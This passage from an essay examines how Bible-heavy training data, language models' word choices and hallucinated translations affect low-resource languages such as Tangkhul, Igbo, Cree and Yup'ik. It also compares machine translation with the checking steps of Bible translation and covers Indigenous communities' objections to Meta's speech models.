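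A high score can also be misleading. Tangkhul has 150,000 to 200,000 speakers, mostly in Manipur in north-east India. The missionary William Pettigrew published its first primer in 1897. For *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul-English*, Vashai and Maiti (2026) gathered 38,336 sentence pairs, roughly four-fifths of them Bible verses. Their best model scored 39.97 BLEU from Tangkhul into English, far above any score for everyday sentences in the Guarani or Kiriol studies.

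But they drew the test sentences at random from the same collection, so most were verses much like those the model had learned from. Testing on verses can give much higher scores than testing on everyday language. In Guarani, the combined model scored 28 on Matthew and 15 on everyday sentences. The test set also had 3,856 sentences, but the training set had left only 3,834 unused, so the two probably overlapped. This would raise the score by an amount that depends on how many sentences they shared.

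The model made basic mistakes on everyday Tangkhul. It translated "Today I will drink more water" as a promise to drink a little milk, and "Stop hanging out at night" as "No night exploration again?" Neither mistake sounds biblical. In these experiments, the usual problem with relying on the Bible was that models got ordinary things wrong. They only occasionally sounded like scripture.

Speech recognition has the same weakness. For many endangered languages, the largest collection of transcribed recordings is a studio reading of the Bible. Le Ferrand, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Transcription*, found that recognisers trained only on such recordings did "shockingly" badly on everyday speech, even worse than recognisers trained on other unsuitable recordings. The Bible recordings did help in a two-stage method that also used contemporary speech, much as the verses helped with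 Guarani.

### Translation into the minority language

Both searches for biblical wording tested translation from a small language into a large one, which is less likely to produce missionary language than the reverse. The German-to-English system had been trained on about 28 million sentence pairs before it was given any Guarani, so it had plenty of ordinary English to draw on. A model trained on the same mixture to translate into Guarani Mbya would learn nearly everything about Guarani sentences from about 9,500 lines, two-thirds of them from the New Testament.

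No published test seems to measure how much missionary wording models use when they write in a minority language. Translation into the minority language is the direction that matters for Timorese students who read schoolwork in Tetun, or for anyone who reads a translated health notice.

Alastruey and colleagues think it may be acceptable for a model to learn to understand a language from the Bible, whose style is often old and formal, but they warn that a model that wrote in that style would sound very unnatural and make various mistakes. Their own test of translation from English into 1,560 languages cannot show how often this happens, because they scored the output partly by how closely it matched a published Bible, which rewarded biblical wording. They also say that none of their automatic measures can judge whether text in these languages reads naturally.

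The smaller studies did not test for inherited wording in this direction either. Rowe and colleagues found that translation from Portuguese into Kiriol was usually the best of their four directions, but they measured general quality, not whether the output sounded like church language. Vashai and Maiti left translation into Tangkhul for later, partly because they expected the model to misplace accents.

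The closest thing to a test comes from speech recognition. Meta trained recognisers for more than a thousand languages, largely on recordings of the New Testament, and *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) reports that their output showed "only little bias" compared with models trained on other material. This is mildly reassuring, since a recogniser writes in the speaker's own language. But it only has to transcribe the words it hears, whereas a translation model has to choose words, and could use the Bible's word for "spirit" or "law" where a speaker would have used another.

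The Bible can also affect a model's output indirectly. To get more ordinary text, Alastruey and colleagues collected web pages in about 2,000 languages. They kept only text that a language-identifying program recognised with enough confidence, and used Bible translations to set the confidence threshold for each language. Text in a spelling that the Bible does not use could fall below that threshold and be left out of the model's training data. This would strengthen the spelling the missionaries chose, although nobody appears to have checked whether it happens.

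Meta has also paid for text that doesn't come from the Bible. Its researchers wrote about 2,200 sentences on five kinds of subject, in short paragraphs of plain language, and had professionals translate them into 109 languages with little data. The Kiriol results suggest that a collection of this size can make a real difference to a model. But the system covers 1,600 languages, and the Bible remains the main source for most of those outside this collection.

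Bible agencies want biblical wording in their drafts, so they have no reason to remove it. For other uses, a direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could train one model with the Bible and another without it, then have both translate sentences about funerals, illness and government into a language such as Setswana. They could ask speakers, including some who do not go to church, which words sounded like a sermon. Domingues and colleagues' count covered only 300 sentences and mainly required someone to read them all.

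## What language models change when they translate

A language model could change a minority language even if it had never been trained on the Bible. When it lacks a word or a fact, it usually writes something plausible instead, and most of what it has learned comes from English and other widely spoken languages. Critics of missions feared that translators would replace the speakers' concepts with their own. Tests on recipes and Igbo customs suggest that language models sometimes do this too, although they seem to invent content at least as often.

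### How a model chooses a word

A Bible translation team tries to settle each key term once. Somebody proposes a word for "spirit", the team tests it with speakers, a consultant questions it, and the team records the decision so that Mark and Romans use the same word. A bad choice is then repeated throughout the book, as the word for ancestors is in the Setswana New Testament.

A language model chooses again every time it reaches the word. It gives each piece of text in its vocabulary a score, which depends on the request and on whatever it has already written. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

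probability of a piece = *e*^(*s*/*T*) ÷ the sum of *e*^(*s*/*T*) over all pieces

Here *s* is the piece's score and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that developers choose. The program then picks a piece at random according to the probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring piece more likely, and at zero the program always picks it.

Suppose a language has three possible words for "spirit", and a model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. Two people who ask separately would get the same word 46% of the time, and ten people would all get the same word less than 1% of the time. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 78%, 20% and 2%, so two people would agree 65% of the time, and all ten about 9% of the time.

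Models are more consistent within a single document, because once they have used a word, they are more likely to use it again. But a clinic that translates two leaflets in separate requests may get two names for the same illness.

A temperature of zero removes the randomness in a model's answers, but its scores still depend on the surrounding text. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a multiple-choice test at that setting, then repeated it with the four answers in a different order. Four models scored significantly lower the second time, although the questions were the same.

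A model that has barely learned a language can give the same word different meanings in different answers. In *AI*, the University of Alberta linguist Antti Arppe (2024) describes asking the free version of ChatGPT several times for common words in Plains Cree, an Indigenous language of western Canada. One list translated *mīcisow*, which describes somebody eating, as "to eat", and another translated it as "good". ChatGPT also translated *nīhithaw* as "to sleep", "you" and "happy".

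Inconsistency has one advantage for speakers, since a model that uses three different words for "spirit" doesn't impose any of them on a community. But a learner can't tell which is right, and people need to see a new term repeatedly before they adopt it. A model can still push a language towards the more common word, as with the Igbo *ha* and *fa*, even if it doesn't use that word consistently in any particular office or school. Users can reduce the inconsistency by including a list of agreed terms in each request, much as Bible translators work from lists of their own.

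### Recipes from eastern India

Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle everyday knowledge that is rare online in *ELR-1000*. Most of the researchers worked for Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people in rural areas to record their languages. Using a phone app, 368 women and 26 men photographed their cooking step by step and described it in text or speech, and were paid $8.68 a recipe. They produced 1,060 recipes in ten languages, ranging from Kaman Mishmi, which few people speak, to Assamese, which many translation systems already support.

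Native speakers translated three recipes from each language into English, so the test covers only 30 of the 1,060. Six models then translated the same recipes twice, once from a bare request and once with added context: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.1 and Aya Expanse 8B. The context described the language and its speakers, and included sample translations and instructions to keep cultural terms and the recipe's structure.

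Two more AI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, compared the results with the human translations, scoring meaning, fluency, comprehensibility and cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5. People checked a sample of the scores, especially where the two models disagreed. Without context, most of the translations were unusable. Context raised Mistral's score from 1.0 to 4.0 or higher, and all the other models improved too. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best both with and without context.

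The table shows how Gemini translated two sentences from the recipes.

| | The dish | The tools |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | star fruit and fish curry | wok, lid, ladle, mortar and pestle, bowl, knife, vegetable basket |
| Gemini without context | bamboo shoot and fish | pan, knife, cutting board, spatula, bowl, ladle, gas stove |
| Gemini with context | star fruit with fish | mortar and pestle, chopping board, knife, stirring spoon, large cooking pot, cleaver, bowl |

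Adding context restored the star fruit and the mortar and pestle. The translation still included the chopping board, which cooks in these communities almost never use, and still left out the vegetable basket. Joshi and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards Western kitchens.

Some of the substitutions probably came from Hindi, a much larger neighbouring language. Models repeatedly translated *jhingi*, a gourd, as prawns or shrimp, probably because they mistook it for *jhinga*, the Hindi word for prawn. They also did better in Khortha and Sadri, which are related to Hindi, than in Bodo, Ho, Santhali, Mundari and Kaman Mishmi, which are not. Most models failed almost completely in those five.

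The models' worst translations were different recipes. Silkworm dishes in Bodo became dishes of mushrooms or ordinary meat. A cook who apparently spoke Ho explained how to make drumstick, a vegetable that grows on trees, and said that a grandfather had taught them to cook it and that it goes well with rice beer. One machine translation was a recipe for "sujani" that included soap nuts for washing and an instruction to wait for the elderly to wake up. It left out the grandfather and the rice beer, and added a note that sujani appeared to be a local name for certain greens.

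Joshi and colleagues call this "fluent falsehood", because the models scored higher for fluency than for meaning. An English reader would have no reason to doubt the sujani recipe. But all the translations were into English, so the test does not show whether a recipe translated into Ho would contain the same gas stove.

### Explaining Igbo customs

Uzor and colleagues tested whether models could explain a culture, which a translator often has to do before choosing a word. Their 296 questions cover Igbo food, festivals, kinship, proverbs, etiquette and funerals. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Native speakers checked each question, and the team changed or dropped those the speakers could not agree on.

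Every question has a multiple-choice form and an open form that asks for a short explanation. Each wrong choice represents a particular misunderstanding. For a proverb about sharing first with the extended family and then within the household, one wrong answer recommends strictly equal portions for each individual, which replaces Igbo family order with Western individualism.

A native-speaking linguist graded the models' open answers to 59 of the questions. On these, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, scored 97.2% and 26.0%. No other model scored above 4.5% on explanations.

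The linguist also scored cultural accuracy and language quality, each from 0 to 2. The table gives averages over questions in English and in Igbo.

| Model | Cultural accuracy | Quality of language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B, trained on African languages | 0.10 | 1.74 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.07 | 1.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 1.93 |
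| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.80 |

The gap between how well the models choose the right answer and how well they explain it is probably smaller than it looks. Most models got at least 96% of the multiple-choice questions right in English, which suggests that many of the wrong options were easy to rule out. One linguist graded the open questions, and another might have been more generous. Still, even a much more lenient grader would have found most of the explanations wrong.

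For six of the eight models, accuracy was about as low in English as in Igbo, so their main problem was missing knowledge of Igbo life. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy score, by contrast, rose from 0.24 when everything was in English to 0.78 when everything was in Igbo. Perhaps an Igbo question makes the model draw on what it learned from Igbo writing, where people are more likely to describe these customs correctly.

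The linguist also labelled the errors. In the English answers, made-up information was the most common, followed by shallow description and then Western assumptions. This ranking is weaker evidence that models impose Western concepts than the chopping boards are. A model that lacks a fact makes one up, and the made-up fact will often be Western because so much of the training text is.

The Igbo study is also a reason to distrust the scores for the Indian recipes. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the other models' answers an average of 0.57 for accuracy, while the linguist gave them 0.05, though the two largely agreed about the quality of the language. The AI judges of the recipes were newer and had human translations to compare with, which should have helped, but one of them was a Gemini model, and a Gemini model received the highest scores.

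Nearly all the models in both tests date from 2024 or 2025. Much stronger ones have come out since and would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but neither test includes them.

### False Cree and garbled Yup'ik

In 2024 Amazon was selling a series of books on the most frequently used words in Plains Cree, Ojibwe, Blackfoot and other languages, at 45 to 65 Canadian dollars each. The Cree teacher Kevin Lewis read a sample of the adjectives volume and found that most of the words were mistranslated or made up, according to APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*. For example, *nikan*, "in the front", was translated as "all". Nobody could find any trace of a Cree expert with the author's name, Thomas Bear.

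Arppe checked eight verbs and seven nouns from the series. Five of the verbs and three of the nouns were entirely wrong, including *amisk*, "beaver", which the book gave as "time".

The books also described Cree as if it were English. Lewis pointed out that Cree doesn't really have adjectives, because it is built around verbs, and that its standard spelling has no capital letters. The eight verbs were "have", "do", "be", "know", "get", "go", "come" and "want", which looks like a list of common English verbs with Cree-looking words beside them. A learner who trusted the book would have learned some wrong words and also picked up English ideas about which words matter.

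Nobody has proved that an AI wrote these books. Three detection programs rated the introduction to the adjectives volume as entirely machine-written, but such programs are unreliable. Better evidence comes from Arppe, who asked ChatGPT for Cree and got the same mixture of real words, wrong meanings and impossible sentences. Amazon removed several of the books after APTN asked about them, but similar ones stayed on sale. *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, published by Anishinabek News, warned readers about an Ojibwe volume and said that Inuktitut and Yurok were also affected.

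The disaster notices that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent to Alaska Natives are a much weaker example of AI error. After the remains of Typhoon Merbok flooded villages on Alaska's west coast in September 2022, FEMA hired a translation service to explain in Yup'ik and Iñupiaq how to apply for help. *Lost in translation* (2023), a report by the public radio station KYUK, called the translations "unintelligible". According to Fortune (2023), one sentence meant "Tomorrow he will go hunting very early, and will (bring) nothing".

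FEMA's Yup'ik and Iñupiaq notices about Merbok disaster aid were probably not translated by AI, although *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, a June 2026 statement by Aidan Pine and two language organisations, describes them as "believed to be AI-translated". KYUK's *FEMA announced a new Merbok disaster aid application deadline this week* (2023) says that the Yup'ik text was a jumble of phrases from an 80-year-old book of Indigenous language and folklore from Russia, and that the Iñupiaq text used the Inuktitut alphabet of north-eastern Canada. Translation models don't usually fail by copying phrases from one old book, but a careless person with a scanned copy could have done so. The notices also went out before the release of ChatGPT.

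Whoever made the notices evidently did not expect anyone to read them closely. Julia Jimmie, a Yup'ik translator, says in High Country News' *Can AI translate Native languages in times of disaster?* that they made her think someone believed nobody spoke the language any more. KYUK's *FEMA under civil rights investigation after ‘unintelligible’ disaster relief application information* (2023) reports that the government opened a civil rights investigation. When another typhoon displaced more than 1,500 people in the region in October 2025, a company that had worked for FEMA advertised for experienced human translators of Yup'ik and Iñupiaq.

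### How machine text can feed back into models

Models trained on web pages that earlier models wrote could spread false text as well as a majority dialect. Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues, who make spelling checkers and other software for the Sámi languages of northern Europe, argue in *The Ethical Question* (2024) that this is far more dangerous for small languages.

South Sámi has at most 500 speakers and a text collection of about two million words. People who learned the language in a few hours of school lessons a week wrote most of the collection. In one survey, 9% of the words in South Sámi texts had spelling errors, compared with 0.65% in Icelandic texts.

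Norwegian and Swedish have also affected South Sámi grammar. The idiomatic way to say "I have red trousers" is literally "mine are red trousers", but many writers now use a verb that means "own". People started this change, and a model trained on the collection could complete it. The model couldn't learn from the texts alone that the language's standards body had recommended a different construction.

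A simple calculation shows why a language's size matters so much. Suppose a language has one million words of human writing online, machines add 500,000 words a year, and nobody removes any. After *t* years, the machine-written share of the total is 0.5*t* ÷ (1 + 0.5*t*). The first and last rows of the table use this assumption for a small language and a very large one. The two middle rows each change one thing for the small language.

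| Illustrative case | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million human words | 33% | 60% | 71% |
| 1 million, and people write 200,000 more each year | 29% | 48% | 56% |
| 1 million, and developers filter out nine-tenths of the machine text | 5% | 13% | 20% |
| 1 billion human words | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.25% |

Half a million words a year is not a lot for a machine. If users of the Tetun translation service had posted one in every thousand of its million monthly documents online, at 500 words each, they would have added that many words in one month.

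Wikipedia is an obvious route for machine-written text into training data, because anyone can post there and developers rely on it heavily. Wiechetek and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which Trond Trosterud, a member of their team, found that only seven of 45 Wikipedias in Indigenous languages from around the Arctic had native speakers among their authors. The survey predates ChatGPT, so people who did not speak these languages were already writing in them, and chatbots let them write much faster.

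A Wikipedia with no fluent authors has nobody to catch translation errors and warn the translators, as editors do on larger Wikipedias. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes how editors checked articles from the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays translators to work with LLMs. They found swapped sources, unsourced sentences and, in an article on a French election, paragraphs based on unrelated material. The editors now block any of the association's translators who make another such error after four warnings within six months.

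The false Cree books and the Scandinavian-style grammar of South Sámi are examples of how such text enters circulation, but there is no evidence yet that training on either has made a later model worse.

### Ways to reverse the loop

Training data with a large share of machine-made text does not have to make a model worse. In *Kakugo*, Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained small models on machine-made text in 54 languages, including Igbo, Yoruba and Māori. A large model, GPT-OSS 120B, wrote questions and answers in each language and translated conversations from English. The researchers then fine-tuned a much smaller model on this text, for less than $50 per language.

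They measured translation with chrF++, which resembles BLEU but mostly compares sequences of characters. In the 14 languages they studied most closely, the average score rose from 20.0 to 30.7 for translation out of English and from 37.6 to 44.9 for translation into English. But the score out of English improved only when they used all the machine text. Every smaller set they tried left it slightly below 20.0.

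The small model improved because it learned from a stronger one, whereas Wiechetek and colleagues fear a loop in which models learn from output no better than their own. Devine and colleagues also chose languages with enough online text for the large model to write them reasonably well, which rules out South Sámi.

Their large model was also in the Igbo test, where it wrote Igbo well but gave fully correct explanations of Igbo customs only 3.4% of the time. A small model that learns Igbo from it may therefore become fluent but also pick up its mistakes about Igbo life, which a translation score would not reveal.

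Text from the community is the best remedy for that problem, and it need not cost much. Karya paid contributors roughly $9,200 for the Indian recipes, which contain about 214,000 words. At that rate, 500,000 words a year would cost about $21,500, plus the wages of the coordinators who trained people and checked their work. However, most of the recipes are in languages with many thousands of speakers, and Joshi and colleagues doubt that a hundred recipes per language are enough to improve a model.

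The smallest languages have too few writers to produce the text a language model needs. Wiechetek and colleagues know of no usable LLM built on less text than Icelandic has, about 2.7 billion words. They estimate that a community of 700 speakers would have to write nonstop for ten years to produce enough for a basic model. Even with text from related languages, someone has to supply the words and customs those languages don't share.

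The same team has shown that some tools need far less text. Its members, who include native speakers, have built spelling checkers and translation programs by writing a language's rules into software by hand. A spelling checker like this can also help developers filter web text by rejecting words that do not exist in the language. It would have caught many of the invented Cree words, but not *amisk*, which is a real Cree word for beaver.

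Adding context to a request takes even fewer resources and works immediately. In the recipe test, it turned Mistral's output from nonsense into usable English with no further training. But somebody has to write the context and get it right. For example, a school could give a model its own list of plant names and kitchen tools, and tell it to leave a word untranslated when the list has no match.

Some communities are already building their own tools. Up Here's *Safe Mode* (2026) reports that Inuit and First Nations people are wary of AI but are trying it as a way to save their languages. Baker's *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (2026) reports that developers across the Inuit regions of Canada are still working on Inuktitut language technology and want it to remain community-owned.

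## Who approves a translation and who can correct it

A community that builds its own language tools can decide when they are good enough to use, but most communities have to rely on somebody else's judgement. Bible agencies put a draft through several checks before printing it, and they disagree about who should give final approval. When an LLM translates for a user, most of those checks don't happen.

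### The steps of a modern Bible translation

Practice varies, but most projects go through similar stages. United Bible Societies' *Quality in Bible Translation* (2023) lists four: drafting, checking within the team, review and testing, and consultancy. The translators are native speakers, and at least one member of the team must have good access to the Hebrew and Greek. A manual from unfoldingWord, a Florida organisation that gives churches free translation tools, describes the checks in much more detail.

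After drafting a passage, the translator reads it aloud to a colleague who did not work on it. The colleague listens once without the source text, to catch anything that sounds odd, and once with it, to catch anything missing or added. The whole team then hears the passage, with one member listening for unnatural wording, another following along in the source text, and a third comparing the key terms with the team's list.

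The team then tests the draft on speakers who have never seen it. The speakers answer questions about the passage or retell it in their own words, and they may not look at any other Bible during the test. If several of them have trouble with the same part, the team rewrites it and tests the new version on different people, because the first group already knows what the passage is about.

Another speaker of the language makes a literal back-translation of the draft for the outside checker. unfoldingWord wants this to be a native speaker who had no part in the draft and does not know the Bible well. People who wrote the draft tend to put down what they intended rather than what the draft says, and people who know the Bible may fill gaps from memory.

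The consultant, usually an outsider, compares the draft with the Hebrew or Greek and questions the team about it. United Bible Societies normally requires consultants to have a doctorate and further professional training. Its consultants often check only samples when they trust the team, while some other agencies check every word. It prefers consultants to talk to the translators with a word-by-word gloss in front of them rather than rely on written back-translations, because a consultant could end up comparing one English text with another and never look at the translation.

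Church leaders who speak the language review the text before publication, and revision starts again some years later. Siebert (2020), a language researcher at Wycliffe Associates, says many people in the field consider a New Testament ageing after 25 years. He doubts that one threshold suits every language.

### One wrong word in 1 Corinthians

One consultant check of 1 Corinthians in Apal, a mostly spoken language of Papua New Guinea, led to 174 changes, ranging from single letters to whole verses (Wade 2013, *It's the Little Things!*).

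One of them corrected a typing error in chapter 15, verse 26, where Paul says that the last enemy to be destroyed is death. The Apal version makes this explicit by adding that people will not die again and again. The Apal for "they will die" is *himavibali*, but somebody entering an earlier correction had typed *hiniavibali*, "they will exist". The sentence then read that people would not exist again and again, which is nearly the opposite of the intended meaning.

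The team could easily have missed this, since they knew what the verse should say, and a spelling checker would accept both words. But a back-translator who had never read the verse would write "they will not exist again and again". A consultant who knew no Apal could compare that line with the Greek and see that something was badly wrong. Wade does not say who caught the mistake, so this example only illustrates how back-translation could have caught it.

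A back-translation can also expose a sentence that is accurate but misleading. In 1 Corinthians 3:15 a builder whose work burns down "will be saved, but only as through fire". The first Apal draft compared him to food cooked on the outside and raw on the inside. Even in literal English, the man seems to stay half-burned, so the team added two sentences in which God heals him.

Many other changes would have been almost invisible in English. Of the 174 changes, the team made 33 to make the text sound more natural and 38 to correct small points of grammar, while only two concerned major errors of interpretation or translation. Yet Wade says the Apal speakers checking the text often looked blank until the team fixed the small things. A consultant who relied only on back-translations could approve a text that its readers would struggle to follow.

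Seniority also affected who could correct a translation. For twenty years the Apal expression for crucifixion could mean that the executioners had laid Jesus himself crosswise along with the timber. Younger members of the team pointed this out once they were old enough for the others to listen.

### Who can stop a translation

The agencies' written rules give the consultant less formal power than one might expect. The Forum of Bible Agencies International is an association of a few dozen agencies that have agreed on common standards. Under its *Basic Principles and Procedures for Bible Translation* (2017), members promise to test drafts widely among speakers and to assess them through a consultant's review "or equivalent process". Its *Statement of Qualifications for Translation Consultants* (2024) describes the consultant as a resource for the team and does not mention a veto.

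In practice, consultants do give or withhold approval. *To Approve or Not?* (Payne 2025) discusses what should guide a consultant who is uneasy about a text that the team is confident in, a dilemma that would hardly arise if consultants only gave advice. The Forum's written rules for sign languages are stricter. They require a certified consultant to approve the translation and the Deaf community to approve the signer and the style.

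Money and copyright also give people power over a translation. Siebert says that translation organisations often control a project's funds and the national Bible Society usually owns the finished text. United Bible Societies does not normally name translators in the published Bible, to protect both the translators and the society that holds the copyright, so a reader who objects to a word has to complain to an institution.

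No single body certifies Bibles. Writing from inside SIL, Boswell (2020) says in *Who says it is a translation?* that people treat a translation as legitimate when a recognised agency backs it or one of the main databases lists it. The Forum approves neither translations nor consultants, and it objected when the publisher of a revised English New Testament advertised the book as Forum-approved.

### What church-led translation changed

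Local churches have always taken part in translation, but Christianity Today's *Local Churches Seize Initiative of Bible Translation* reports that they lacked authority over the final decisions. Newer methods try to give them that authority. unfoldingWord holds that a church has the right to judge translations into its own language, whatever its present experience or training. An outside checker should ask questions and leave the decisions to the translators.

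| Step | Who can stop the text in an agency-led project | Who can stop it under unfoldingWord's method |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The translators, within the agency's rules | The translators, within unfoldingWord's guidelines |
| Team review | The team | The team |
| Testing with new speakers | Nobody formally; the team decides what to change | Speakers in effect, since the text should not go on until they can answer the questions |
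| Back-translation | Nobody; it supplies evidence | Nobody; it supplies evidence |
| Consultant's check | The consultant, in practice | Usually the team, after discussing the checker's questions |
| Local approval | Church leaders may object, but often lack the final say | Church leaders |
| Publication and revision | The publisher, often the national Bible Society | Church leaders, though unfoldingWord controls its own website |

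unfoldingWord still sets conditions. Before it publishes a translation on its website, church leaders have to affirm its statement of faith and translation guidelines, and it expects the text to agree with that theology. It admits that it cannot verify the translations and has to trust the leaders. The churches can go on editing their own copy online. Bible Translation Tools' *Checking Level Three*, part of another manual for church-led work, treats approval by the wider churches as a way to validate a translation but does not require it for distribution. Under that rule, nobody at the highest level can stop a text from circulating.

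Agencies also have a practical reason to hand over the checking. A consultant who checked 100 verses a day for 100 days a year would need just over three years to check one Bible. ETEN Lab's *Overview of Church and Community Based (CBBT) QA Cycle* lists serving many projects without a large increase in agency support as one aim. Siebert says that a church-led New Testament may take only two to four years, compared with an average of about twelve under the prevailing model. His employer promotes the method, and a faster translation isn't necessarily better.

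Churches can direct the checking of a translation while still working with a consultant. *From Agency-Centered to Church-Centered Quality Assurance* (Matawal, Wright and Gonzalez, 2023) describes a community in Nigeria whose New Testament went through the older, consultant-led process. For the Old Testament, church leaders are directing the checking, and the consultant still works with them. The leaders have recruited many more checkers and offered rooms in their churches.

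Approval can also hide disagreement. Paul (2023), in *Local Ownership, Community Consensus and Quality in Bible Translation*, reports on a translation in West Asia that was approved for publication after years of work with local leaders. Those leaders still differed widely over how acceptable it was, and some of their positions contradicted each other.

In places where Christianity is new, the church with authority over a translation may be tiny. Mission Network News' *unfoldingWord builds hub for Bible translators working in unreached communities* describes church planters who translate the Bible themselves because no trained translators are available. unfoldingWord offers them videos, coaching and an AI chat assistant.

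Speakers outside the church gain little from the change. They are good judges of whether a verse is clear, because testing works best with people who do not already know the Bible, but they usually have no vote on the key terms. A worshipper of Èṣù could tell a translation team that he understood a verse perfectly and still have no say in whether it used his god's name for the devil. The Forum's sign-language rules go a little further by recommending that the community check include non-Christian Deaf people. unfoldingWord tells checkers to discuss how people understand words about the spirit world, which would at least bring the problem up.

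### The same steps when an LLM translates

Boswell says that a Portuguese Bible made with Google Translate would count as a translation, but that the useful question is whether Bible translators would recognise it as a legitimate one. A user who asks an LLM to translate a letter or a health leaflet has no such group to turn to. The table compares this use with the steps of a Bible project.

| Step | When an LLM translates for a user | What could be added |
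|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Exists. The model writes a draft in seconds, usually without an agreed list of terms. | A word list from speakers, included in each request |
| Team review | Partly exists. The user can ask the model to check its own work. | Another speaker reads anything meant for the public |
| Testing with new speakers | Usually missing for the text itself. Developers test models on sample texts. | Speakers answer questions about typical leaflets and lessons |
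| Back-translation | Exists if the user asks for it. | A speaker or a different system works from the translation alone |
| Consultant's check | Usually missing. | A nurse, lawyer or teacher who knows both languages checks risky texts |
| Local approval | Usually missing. The company decides when to offer a language. | A language body can delay or withdraw support for its language |
| Revision | Partly exists. Users can edit their own copy, and the company can change the system. | A public list of reported errors and what the company did about them |

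Back-translation is the easiest step to get wrong. A user who knows no Apal might ask a model to translate a notice into Apal and then back into English. Because the same model wrote both versions, it may repeat its mistake in reverse. If it uses the Apal word for "exist" to mean "die", it will translate that word back as "die", and the English will look perfect. It may also turn a garbled sentence into sensible English by guessing what the writer meant. This is the problem unfoldingWord tries to avoid by choosing a back-translator who has not seen the source.

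Bible verses are probably the worst case for back-translation by an LLM, because its training data contains many copies of 1 Corinthians in English. Given the faulty Apal verse, it might well reproduce the familiar promise about death from that data. Bible teams that use AI for drafting would be unwise to use a model trained on the Bible for back-translation as well.

A Bible team tests the passage that people will read, but the developer of a translation model tests a sample of its output and releases the model if the average is good enough. A clinic cannot tell from even a very good average whether the leaflet it printed gives the right dose.

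Putting every text through all seven steps would take away the main benefit of machine translation, which is that it is quick and cheap. A public warning needs a check, but a message to a cousin doesn't, because the cousin can ask what it meant. A single Yup'ik reader could have stopped the unintelligible notices that FEMA sent to Alaska after Typhoon Merbok.

### Where an LLM is easier to correct

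A printed Bible is slow to change, whereas Google corrected its Yoruba translation of "devil" in about a week without reprinting anything. That correction later disappeared.

Users can also refuse what a model gives them by asking for a different word, requesting their own dialect or closing the program. People whose language has only one Bible don't have these options in church. Rejecting a chatbot's suggestion is also safe, whereas most Igbo clergy were reportedly afraid to give a written opinion on Union Igbo.

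These advantages depend on the user knowing the language. A fluent speaker may recognize a mistranslation that a child learning the language would copy. The person who requests a translation is also often not the person who reads it, as when a government office sends out a notice. The reader then can't request another version.

If a speaker tells a chatbot that it has used the wrong word, the chatbot may apologise and use the right one for the rest of the conversation, but other users may still get the wrong word the next day. A Bible revision takes years, but everyone who buys the new edition gets the correction. Wade describes a teenager who was reading a trial edition of 1 John in Apal and told the translation adviser that a pronoun should be plural. The adviser could get the text changed, but few people who use a translation app know who could do the same for them.

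### Meta's speech models

Checking a translation does not settle who may use a community's texts and recordings to build a model. The best-known dispute over such use concerns the speech models Meta released in 2023, which were trained largely on readings of the New Testament.

For *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, Meta's researchers downloaded recordings and texts from Faith Comes By Hearing, a ministry that distributes audio Bibles, and from two other Bible sites. They collected about 55,000 hours of recordings in 1,362 languages. For 1,107 of these languages, they matched enough speech to written verses to build systems that convert speech to text and text to speech. Another system guesses which of 4,017 languages a person is speaking. Meta put the models online for others to use.

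Most recordings had a single reader. The researchers trained a separate artificial voice for each language, usually from one recording, so a voice in a small language could sound a lot like the person who read the New Testament aloud. About 38% of the languages had only dramatised recordings with background music. The researchers removed the music with software and discarded passages that seemed to have several actors.

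The researchers found it very hard to recruit listeners who spoke so many languages. People who rated how natural the voices sounded had to know the language only if it was English. To test whether the voices pronounced the right words in all 1,107 languages, the researchers ran them through speech recognisers trained on the same New Testament collection. Of the voices, 945, or 85%, averaged no more than one wrong character in twenty. A voice could therefore pass without any speaker of the language hearing it.

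The researchers consulted Christian ethicists, who told them that most Christians would not regard the New Testament as too sacred for machine learning. They also asked native speakers about a few languages in which the recognisers seemed to overuse religious words. In Persian, for example, the system wrote "Jesus" and "spirit" where a comparison model did not. The researchers say they could not find speakers for most of the languages.

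The ethicists' answer concerns the sacredness of the text. It leaves open whether the readers would have agreed to the use of their voices and whether the communities wanted the models.

Meta has a reasonable case as well. Most of these languages had little or no speech technology, and a voice that reads a health notice aloud can help people who cannot read. Since the models are public, a community with some technical help can improve them without waiting for Meta. Asking more than a thousand communities beforehand would have taken years, and in some it would have been hard to know whom to ask.

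### The 2026 statement and OCAP

In June 2026 Pine, the First Peoples' Cultural Council in British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project in the United States criticised Meta's voices for four Indigenous languages of Canada in their statement on AI and Indigenous languages. They say Meta scraped the recordings, apparently in breach of Faith Comes By Hearing's terms, and released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people who had read the text. They also say that Meta's researchers, in a later journal version of the paper, reported consulting no Indigenous communities or speakers before building and releasing the voices.

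Communities also fear that other people could use the models to produce offensive material in their languages or to imitate particular people, especially those who have died. An open licence makes such uses easier because nobody has to ask permission.

The statement makes four main demands of companies:

- The communities that take part should own all the data and models, and decide how anyone may use artificial speech.
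- Companies should not release data or models openly without clear consent from a community's language authority.
- Consent should be free, informed and given in advance, and companies should keep seeking it throughout a project, including before release.
- Companies should help to develop better software against scraping.

Communities are also advised not to rush into partnerships, to publish terms of use for any language material online, and to consider restricting access to some of it.

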